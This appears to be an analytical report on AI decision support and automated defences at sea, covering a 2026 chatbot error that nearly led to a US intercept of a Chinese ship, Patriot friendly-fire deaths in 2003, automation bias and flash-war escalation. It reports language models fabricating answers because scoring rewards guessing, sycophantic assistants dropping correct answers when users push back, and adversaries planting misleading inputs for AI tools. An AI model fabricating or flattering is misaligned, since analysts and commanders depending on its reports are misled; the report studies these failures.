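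Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests of language models encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. They proposed deducting points for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering then gains points on average only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k*, which means

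*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If *k* is 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The formula has the same form as the one for a crew deciding whether to fire, and in both the right value of *k* depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer training a chatbot for office work has little reason to set *k* as high as a boarding operation would require.

Hallucination may not be the whole explanation. Manifests describe goods in a few words, and items such as vacuum pumps and carbon fibre have both ordinary and nuclear uses. People also misjudge such goods. In 2002 American analysts mistakenly judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium. The tubes were for artillery rockets. If the chatbot made a similar mistake about a real item, a rule against invented facts would not have caught it, but an engineer who knew the item might have.

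Someone could also have planted the error, though nobody has suggested that this happened in the case of the Chinese ship. A chatbot that searches public sources will read pages that a rival has written, and a shipping notice is easy to forge. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list misleading inputs of this kind among the ways an adversary could corrupt such software.

### How a guess comes to look like a fact

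Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, noted that the familiar format of the chatbot's flawed analysis apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence report by the time commanders read it. A well-organised report used to be some evidence of care because somebody had spent hours on it, but AI can produce the same layout in seconds from a weak source.

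Many Western intelligence services use a letter to grade the reliability of a source and a number to grade the credibility of its information, from A1 down to F6. F6 means that neither can be judged. An unchecked chatbot answer should be graded F6, but a language model asked to complete a standard form may well enter a higher grade. CNN's account does not cover whether or how the analyst's report graded its sources.

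A claim can also look confirmed simply because it arrives several times. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a ship carries nuclear parts, and each independent report multiplies the odds by ten. The probability rises to about 1 per cent after one report, 9 per cent after two and 50 per cent after three. If all three reports repeat a single chatbot answer, the probability should stay at about 1 per cent. A reader who sees only the finished reports cannot tell whether 1 per cent or 50 per cent is right.

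News coverage of the Chinese ship shows how easily this happens. Within two days, Ynet, The Straits Times and many others had reported the story, all relying on CNN. Copies can also introduce errors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered that the report came from AI, but in CNN's account, officials discovered this about the analyst's own report.

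Circular reporting predates language models. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile biological-weapons laboratories. Language models make such repetition easier. If one office's software summarises a false report and another's summarises that summary, the claim soon appears in several documents that no one has checked against the original.

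### Answers that match the user's expectations

Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure.

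The wording of a question can have the same effect in intelligence work. An analyst who asks which items on a manifest could serve a nuclear programme invites a list of suspicious items, while asking what the cargo most probably is may reveal that it is pumps for a desalination plant. Nobody has reported how the analyst in the Chinese-ship case phrased the question.

China's armed forces have the same worry. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes an article of 9 June in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" and warned that it could create "information cocoons", in which software confirms choices that commanders have already made and ignores the alternatives. It argued that these biases would make tactical and strategic miscalculations more likely as armed forces put generative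 AI into command, intelligence assessment and war games. The newspaper was addressing its own side, so the warning is probably sincere. An American crew could therefore one day face a Chinese boarding party or missile because of a chatbot's mistake in Beijing.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that people are less likely to look for errors in an output that fits what they already believe. A sycophantic answer will usually fit, so users may be least likely to check the answers that most need it. Automation bias adds to the problem, since users may trust the software even when they had no opinion beforehand.

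Human staff can also be too deferential, as the Navy found on the *Gettysburg*. A commander can reduce this deference by rewarding dissent or by ordering an officer to argue the other side. An even simpler test for a chatbot is to ask the question twice, once suggesting that the cargo is dangerous and once that it is harmless. If the chatbot agrees both times, its answer is worthless as evidence.

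### The *Yinhe* and other mistakes without AI

American intelligence made a very similar mistake in 1993. That July, the United States told China that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make chemical weapons. China denied that they were aboard. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited for about three weeks in international waters near the Strait of Hormuz while the governments argued. Saudi officials then searched the ship at the port of Dammam, with American experts present, and found neither chemical. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

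Long before chatbots existed, American intelligence accused a Chinese ship of carrying weapons material to Iran and was completely wrong. That mistake was harder to correct than the one in 2026. Two governments argued about it for about six weeks, until inspectors opened the containers. In 2026, officials found the error as soon as they looked at how the analyst had produced the report. If someone checks, a false claim based on one chatbot answer may be easier to disprove than one based on several human sources.

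The speed of the response was the greater danger in 2026. In 1993 the United States took its accusation to Beijing and waited for permission to search. CNN's account of the 2026 incident mentions no such approach, and aircraft were in the air before anyone found the mistake. AI may have shortened the time between a suspicion and an official report, but the war with Iran probably mattered more. The law of naval warfare lets a state at war stop neutral merchant ships to look for contraband, so the United States could have claimed a right to board that it did not have in 1993. Commanders in a war also have more ships and aircraft nearby, and more reason to hurry.

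A mistake made without AI has already killed Chinese citizens. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. Reviewers missed the error because they checked the target against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address.

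Out-of-date records may also have contributed to the other case the senators raised, a strike in February 2026 that killed nearly 200 people at a school in Minab, Iran. According to Sommer's account of their letter, commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings that databases linked to AI were badly out of date. A model that accurately repeats an old record can put people at the target in just as much danger as one that hallucinates.

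### Rapid adoption without a common standard

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, it covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and includes an initiative to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Under a memo quoted by The Jerusalem Post, all three million of the department's civilian and military staff would get direct access to top American models, including for classified work. Hegseth also promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some bureaucratic barriers may be pointless paperwork, but others are checks, such as a second signature on an intelligence report.

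The Pentagon still has the responsible-AI principles it adopted in 2020, which require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment in using it. A system is traceable if staff can follow how it reached its result. If the report on the Chinese ship had been traceable, any reader could have followed the words "nuclear weapons" back to a line in the manifest or an intercept. But the principles do not specify what an analyst must check or who must sign a report before it goes out.

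CNN's sources described a decentralised push in which organisations use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying their output. Some commands may have good rules of their own, but a commander who receives a report from elsewhere cannot know which rules its author followed.

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They think policymakers have paid little attention to such software because a person still makes the final decision. In the Chinese-ship case, people made every decision, including the one to circulate the report.

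A shortage of experienced staff makes checking harder. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, says the targeting career field withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He is also right that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but an order to verify everything will achieve little in an office where nobody is qualified to do it.

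### The case for AI in intelligence work

Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can read, and an unread intercept can lead to deaths, just as a misread one can. The watch on the *Stark* had warnings about the Iraqi fighter but did not put them together in time. Software that combined all the reports on an aircraft might have helped.

Senior officers say AI already makes a difference. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August that faster collection and analysis let his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One (2026). He runs the command where the analyst worked, so he is hardly neutral. There is also some evidence from exercises. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American Army corps using Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, needed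 about 20 people for work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

However, those figures measure output and provide little information about accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office writes 1,000 reports a month, that 1 per cent contain a dangerous error, and that reviewers catch nine errors in ten, so one bad report a month gets through. AI then halves the error rate and lets the office write 5,000 reports a month. These contain 25 dangerous errors, and if the hurried reviewers now catch only six in ten, 10 bad reports get through. That is ten times as many as before, even though each draft is half as likely to contain a dangerous error. If the office had kept to 1,000 reports and spent the time it saved on review, it would have let through at most one bad report every two months.

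Nobody has published figures on how often these errors occur. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but did not say how many, or how often analysts make them without AI. The Maritime Executive noted that newer models produce fabricated information less often than older ones. This suggests that a smaller share of answers will be wrong, though people may check them less as they improve.

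Supporters of rapid adoption also argue that rivals will not wait. American officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind an adversary it might have to fight. Others are using the technology. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked user used Anthropic's Claude to help build software that tracked American naval positions from public information, until Anthropic disrupted the operation. But one of CNN's sources, quoted by Ornedo, said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and a navy gains no advantage from being first with a report that is wrong.

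### Where a check would have caught the error

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, and to have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage. They also call for logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, more testing before use, common purchasing standards, and training for commanders as well as analysts. Most of this would help after an error, because investigators could see who had asked the chatbot what, but it might do less to prevent one. A record of a model's reasoning can look sensible yet omit what produced the answer, and an accountable officer can sign a false report in good faith. Rules written for strikes also might not cover a boarding.

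*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that intelligence services must keep the traditional discipline of checking information against several sources. The Curveball and Belgrade embassy cases show that those sources have to be independent of one another, so a second chatbot that reads the same intercept does not count.

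Applied to the Chinese ship, these ideas suggest a check at each step:

| Step | Check | Errors that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst opens the manifest and the intercepts behind the answer | A false manifest or a misleading intercept |
| AI formats the finding | The report states that a chatbot identified the cargo | Readers who skip the notes on sources |
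| The report circulates | A second analyst judges the evidence without seeing the first conclusion | A mistake in documents that both analysts use |
| Forces prepare to board | Planners demand the original evidence before aircraft take off | A false claim with several human sources, as with the *Yinhe* |

Officials seem to have made something like the last of these checks, but only after the aircraft had taken off. The first would have taken far less effort. If the manifest and the intercepts contained nothing about nuclear parts, an analyst could have found this out at a desk, probably within an hour.

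A crew following a merchant ship can usually spare an hour for someone to read the original documents, unlike a crew facing an aircraft. At 14 knots a cargo ship covers about 340 nautical miles in a day, and a navy can usually keep it in sight during that check. The exception is a ship about to enter a hostile port, where a delay could let a real weapons cargo escape. Planners could prepare for that case by starting the check when they first order ships or aircraft to follow the suspect, so the boarding party does not have to wait.

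## How automated defences fire and how people supervise them

A crew under missile attack may have only half a minute to respond, so it has to hand part of the decision to fire to a machine in advance. Most of these machines follow fixed rules and are older than modern AI. Some have killed people by mistake, and the inquiries that followed are among the best public evidence of how well people can supervise a weapon that acts in seconds.

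### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Air and missile defences generally have three modes, though the names vary:

| Mode | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks contacts | Chooses the target and fires |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies contacts, ranks threats and prepares the shot | Approves each shot, or the weapon stays silent |
| Automatic | Does all of this and fires | Can stop a shot, but the weapon fires if nobody does |

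Semi-automatic and automatic modes differ most when the supervisor does nothing. If the officer is distracted, the weapon holds its fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode. A gun in automatic mode might have protected the *Stark*, but it could also fire on a harmless contact.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has both of these modes. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In automatic mode, operators can halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight, but have few ways to influence the steps in between. They can also put the launchers on standby, which stops the system from firing at all.

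On American ships with the Aegis combat system, the crew sets the conditions for automatic fire in advance. The crew can limit this to contacts above a certain speed, below a certain height or coming from one direction, and a switch in the combat information centre can block every launch. Many ships also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past the ship's other defences. It can find, track and shoot at a target by itself.

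In ten seconds, a supervisor can check one or two facts, such as whether the contact answers an identification query or is flying along a route that friendly aircraft use. The supervisor has time to veto but seldom to reassess what the contact is. The crew usually makes the more important decision hours earlier, when it chooses the mode and the conditions. If those conditions rest on a false belief about what may appear, the crew has made part of its miscalculation before the encounter begins.

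### Why crews need automatic modes

The curve of the earth hides low-flying missiles until they are close. If a ship's radar stands *h* metres above the water and a missile flies at *t* metres, the radar can first see it at a distance in kilometres of roughly

4.1 × (√*h* + √*t*).

This distance is about 28 km for a radar at a height of 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres. The table shows how long different weapons take to cover it, and how many shots an officer could approve in that time if each approval took ten seconds.

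| Weapon | Speed | Time to reach the ship | Shots approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone | 50 m/s | 9 minutes | 55 |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 9 |
| Supersonic missile | 1,000 m/s | 28 seconds | 2 |

These are upper limits, because the radar needs time to form a track and the ship's own missiles need time to reach the target. An officer who insisted on approving every shot against a dozen subsonic missiles would not have time to fire at three or more of them. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A subsonic missile covers a mile in about six seconds.

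A single slow drone, by contrast, leaves a person plenty of time to decide whether to fire. Only a large swarm, or drones too small for the radar to detect early, would force a crew to use automatic mode. The time to decide matters in the gray zone, where a drone near a warship is far more likely to be filming it than attacking it.

Hawley, a severe critic of how the Army used Patriot, still accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once calls for a high degree of automation. Evidence from the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports this view. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the batteries also shot down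 two allied aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed both of the Tornado's crew.

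The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found several failures behind the shot:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world, including ones that Iraq was not known to have. A descending Tornado met them.
- The aircraft did not answer the battery's coded identification query, probably because a power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning.
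- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler identification code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The crew followed its rules of engagement. Having a person fully in the loop with a minute to think did not help, because almost everything that person knew came from the computer.

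After this, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer wanted only to prepare to fire, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile but hit an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

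An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the launch crew probably never knew it was shooting at an aircraft. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the operators either.

The two deaths on 22 March happened because a person trusted a wrong label. The death on 2 April happened when an improvised safeguard failed, because an order that sounded like preparation had become an order to shoot. A rule that a person must approve every launch might have prevented the April death, but it would not have prevented the two in March.

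### What the Army knew beforehand

Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), but the information did not reach operator training. The system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army confident in it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with so little training.

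The default settings made this worse. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, the batteries faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, alongside some 41,000 coalition flights. MIT Technology Review reported in 2005 that flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength had also contributed by leading the coalition to deploy too many batteries, which increased the chance that one of them would misidentify a given aircraft.

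Two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Measured against traffic, the rate was about one mistake per 20,000 flights. The gap between these figures is another example of the base-rate problem. If the batteries had monitored the same traffic in peacetime, with no real missiles to shoot at, and made the same two errors, every shot would have been a mistake.

People cannot intercept ballistic missiles manually, so no human error rate exists for that task. But they can identify aircraft, and the Army's early guidance had told crews not to use automatic mode against aircraft. The anti-radiation missile was a difficult case between the two, because it was fast enough to justify a hurried shot but looked similar to a descending jet on radar.

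### Automation bias and distrust

Automation bias was part of the explanation in 2003, and experiments have since tried to measure it. In the largest one on a military task, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, saw advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

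Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If crews behave the same way, a short course on a new system could be worse than none, since it may produce confidence without much understanding. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and no lives depended on their answers.

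Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also in 2024, asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their answers, including decisions to kill, and became much less accurate. This is a harsh test because the advice contained no information.

Professional training does not remove the risk that people will follow wrong advice from a machine. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with help from a chatbot. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received only sound advice. The doctors had far more time than an air defence crew has, and they were free to ignore the chatbot.

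Research with serving troops has found distrust more often than uncritical trust. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes and reported in 2019 that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly soldiers were close to the target. Human pilots on the ground flew those drones, so the preference was about trust in a remote crew as much as in a machine. Surveys of American officers by Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, suggest that their trust in AI depends on conditions such as human oversight. People with a minute left to decide may not act as they say they would in a survey, and public experiments on serving air defence crews remain rare.

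Distrust can also cost lives. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often abandoned it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The US Air Force reacted similarly in 2003. After the F/A-18 was lost, it took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence, though there is often too little time to ask before a ballistic missile arrives. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. John Babick, writing in CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, describes the dilemma of a destroyer's second-in-command, who needs sailors to trust onboard AI enough to use it but not so much that they stop thinking.

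How much a supervisor should interfere depends on how common real attacks are. Suppose a supervisor stops a share *c* of the mistaken shots but wrongly stops a share *s* of the necessary ones. In 2003 the mistaken shots killed three people. If each of the nine ballistic missiles would have killed 20 people (an invented figure), supervision saves 3*c* lives and loses 180*s*. A supervisor who catches half of the mistakes then saves lives on balance only if they wrongly stop fewer than 1 in 120 necessary shots. If real attacks are a hundred times rarer, as they may well be on a gray-zone patrol, the same supervisor could wrongly stop up to about eight in ten and still save lives on average. A successful attack on a warship could kill far more than 20 people, which would lower the limit.

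Units may also set their systems differently. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams that receive the same data. One fires on the software's recommendation, while the other waits for a human review. She proposes common thresholds. A high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would require review and a low one would require more information. This would make allies more predictable to one another, but the displayed confidence would then determine the response, so the thresholds would have to change with the base rate.

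### American and Chinese rules on human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the setting.

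US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects such as missiles rather than people. The 2023 version has a similar exemption for systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. Patriot and Phalanx are the kind of weapon these exemptions describe. The exemption for defending crewed ships is sensible because an incoming missile leaves no time for deliberation, but the best-documented accidents have involved the same class of weapon.

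The policy was in dispute in 2026. In June, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though a panel's approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

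China has not published an equivalent directive, so outsiders know its position mainly from its diplomats' statements at international talks. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper that year described such weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that may exceed human expectations. Hardly any real weapon has all five, and a Chinese system that fires by itself but has an off switch would not fit the description, just as an American one with a supervisor can be exempt from senior review.

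Each government can therefore leave its defences in automatic mode and still say that people control its weapons. Neither set of rules covers encounters between different countries' automated systems.

### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and later wrote the preface to Hawley's report, has described the danger as a "flash war". In this scenario, two rivals deploy systems that respond to each other in seconds. Each keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the two will interact. One system makes a mistake or reacts to something harmless, and the other treats this as an attack. The systems then exchange fire faster than officers on either side can understand what is happening. By the time anyone intervenes, people have died and each government has evidence that the other attacked.

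Scharre compares this with the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' report, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. At one point the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon and then recovered most of the loss.

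Each of these programs worked properly and followed a rule that seemed reasonable alone, but their combination caused the crash. Deception may also have contributed, since a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted trying to move prices by placing orders he meant to cancel. A rival at sea would have similar reasons to feed false signals to an automated defence.

The market recovered partly because the futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to rise. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a halt, and no one can undo a missile hit afterwards.

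But the analogy with high-speed trading makes the danger look more general than it is. Traders want to transact with one another thousands of times a second, whereas warships in the gray zone almost never fire. A navy also loses little by leaving its weapons in manual mode on a quiet day, while a slow trader loses money.

In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson applies the idea to an imagined crisis in the Western Pacific. Software detects unusual fleet movements and warns of a possible missile launch, other software repositions the defences, and political leaders receive recommended responses within minutes. She warns that systems on several sides could produce feedback that nobody can fully anticipate. In her scenario, however, people still choose the response. They may choose badly because they are rushed, but that is a different danger from machines fighting before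 anybody knows.

### A wargame and a plan for disputed islands

RAND tried to study such interactions in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), using a wargame set in a future East Asian confrontation. The United States, its allies and China all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Human players commanded the forces and chose how much autonomy to give them.

The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also switched to greater autonomy to signal resolve, like the man who rocks the boat in Schelling's example. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

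One game cannot show how often this would happen. The players risked nothing, the designers decided what the machines could do, and a different scenario might have produced a different result. The game is better evidence that sensible people can reach such an outcome than that real governments would. Its finding about signals deserves more attention than the escalation, because the problem it identifies can arise without any technical failure if a player believes that a more dangerous setting will look impressive.

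A Chinese proposal of 2026 would put the idea into practice on disputed islands. Researchers at the China Coast Guard Academy and Dalian Maritime University published it in July in *Command Control & Simulation*, the journal that carried the academy's simulation of coastguard encounters a month later. The Star's *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* describes three rings of uncrewed defences around an island or reef:

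- In the outer ring, armed drones and fast surface craft launch missiles or torpedoes at threats.
- In the middle ring, drones and uncrewed boats jam and confuse the attacker's electronics.
- In the inner ring, small craft, underwater vehicles and exploding drones destroy whatever gets through.

AI chips on each vehicle would let it assess its surroundings and keep operating when communications are limited. The researchers cite defence as a reason, saying Ukraine's cheap naval drones have shown how swarms can overwhelm large crewed ships. They also want the system to survive the loss of some of its parts. But nobody may be able to call back a vehicle that keeps working without a link, and China's own diplomats condemned a similar feature in 2018. The first American directive dealt with this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing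 contact.

The paper is a theoretical study that calls for trials at sea, and its authors do not set coastguard policy, but others have similar ideas. Chen reported that an earlier study in the same journal, by Chinese military engineers, found that drones alone could blockade an island, while American planners have a drone-based plan called "Hellscape" for defending Taiwan. Both Taipei and Beijing are adding autonomous technology to monitor remote outposts in the South China Sea, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan’s robodogs signal military shift to unmanned systems in rivalry with China* (2026). This technology is for monitoring, but its sensors could later direct weapons.

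### Which steps have really happened

Parts of the flash-war scenario have happened, mostly between friendly forces. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, metallic strips that confuse radar. The frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*. FlightGlobal reported that in 2003 a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the Patriot battery for an enemy one.

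| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An automated defence fires by mistake | Patriot in 2003 |
| One force's defensive action sets off another's weapon | *Missouri* and *Jarrett* in 1991, the F-16 in 2003, all on the same side |
| Rivals at peace exchange automatic fire | Wargames and imagined crises only |
| The exchange grows faster than people can stop it | Financial markets only |

In both military cases the chain stopped after one reaction. To see what would keep it going, let *k* be the average number of automatic shots that each automatic shot provokes from the other side. If *k* is below 1, one mistaken shot leads on average to a total of

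1 / (1 − *k*)

shots, including the first. With *k* at 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. If *k* is above 1, the number keeps growing until someone intervenes or the weapons run out. With *k* at 1.2 and five seconds between reactions, one mistake would lead to nearly 50 shots in the first minute.

*k* is probably close to zero for the defences that ships carry today. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles does not attack the rival's ship, so it does not trigger the rival's gun. *k* rises when automatic weapons shoot at the other side's drones, boats or launchers, particularly if those can shoot back. The outer ring of the island proposal would raise *k*, because its missiles and torpedoes would set off their targets' defences and might also trigger a return strike. Whether a system intercepts weapons or attacks the vehicles that launch them matters more for this risk than how sophisticated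 its software is.

Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that damage and casualties drive escalation, whether or not the weapon used AI. When experts at a workshop ranked possible responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic, they most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and did not want a rapid exchange of missiles. However, the workshop involved no real casualties. Kunertova also thinks that speed and opaque software leave more room for error.

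### Whether delays and caps would help

A delay slows each reaction without changing *k*. In the example above, a one-minute wait before each response would reduce the first minute's total from nearly 50 shots to about two. The delay helps only if somebody uses the minute to find out what happened and stop the next shot. As the Tornado case showed, an extra minute may not help a crew that keeps looking at the same wrong label.

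How much a delay matters depends on the target's speed. Ten seconds is more than a third of the 28 seconds a supersonic missile takes to reach a ship, but less than 2 per cent of the nine minutes a slow drone takes. A navy could therefore let its last-ditch guns fire automatically at fast incoming missiles and still require a person's approval for drones, boats and aircraft. If a large swarm arrived, the captain could widen the automatic setting, but that would at least be a deliberate decision.

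Caps affect *k* directly. A limit on range would stop an automatic weapon from continuing to fire at a contact that has turned away, and a ban on automatic fire at launchers would remove the most dangerous step in the chain. A limit on the number of shots is riskier, because a rival who learned that a ship would stop after ten shots could send eleven drones.

A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, but rival navies have no shared operator who can impose a pause on both. Either side can still lower the risk by itself, because a chain of reactions continues only if both systems keep responding. Holding back weakens a side's defence only slightly against slow drones, but much more against fast missiles. The side that holds back must also ensure that everyone who gives orders knows which mode the weapons are in. In 2003, a commander who wanted a second look asked for his launchers to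 be made ready and unintentionally caused a missile to fire.

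## How uncrewed vehicles change an encounter

A navy facing a slow drone can hold its fire at little risk to its own crew, or destroy the drone without killing anyone aboard. Scholars disagree about whether this makes encounters between rivals safer.

### Restraint and moral hazard

When a government loses a drone, no crew is killed or captured, so it can protest or say nothing, and let the matter drop. Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones*.

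Opponents focus on the earlier decision to send the machine. A commander who would hesitate to fly a crew close to a rival's missiles may send a drone without much thought, and the rival may shoot at it with as little thought. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take greater risks when they do not bear the consequences. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military journal, argues that, partly for this reason, drones and autonomous systems make unintended escalation more likely.

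The two arguments are compatible. Lin-Greenberg's argument is about how a government responds to an incident, while the moral-hazard argument is about how many incidents occur and how rough they get. Drones could therefore increase the total danger over a year even if they made each incident less dangerous.

### What governments did when they lost a drone

On 15 December 2016, an unarmed American survey ship, the *Bowditch*, was recovering two underwater gliders off Subic Bay in the Philippines when a boat from a Chinese navy ship took one of them. The Americans asked for it back by radio, without success. China returned it five days later.

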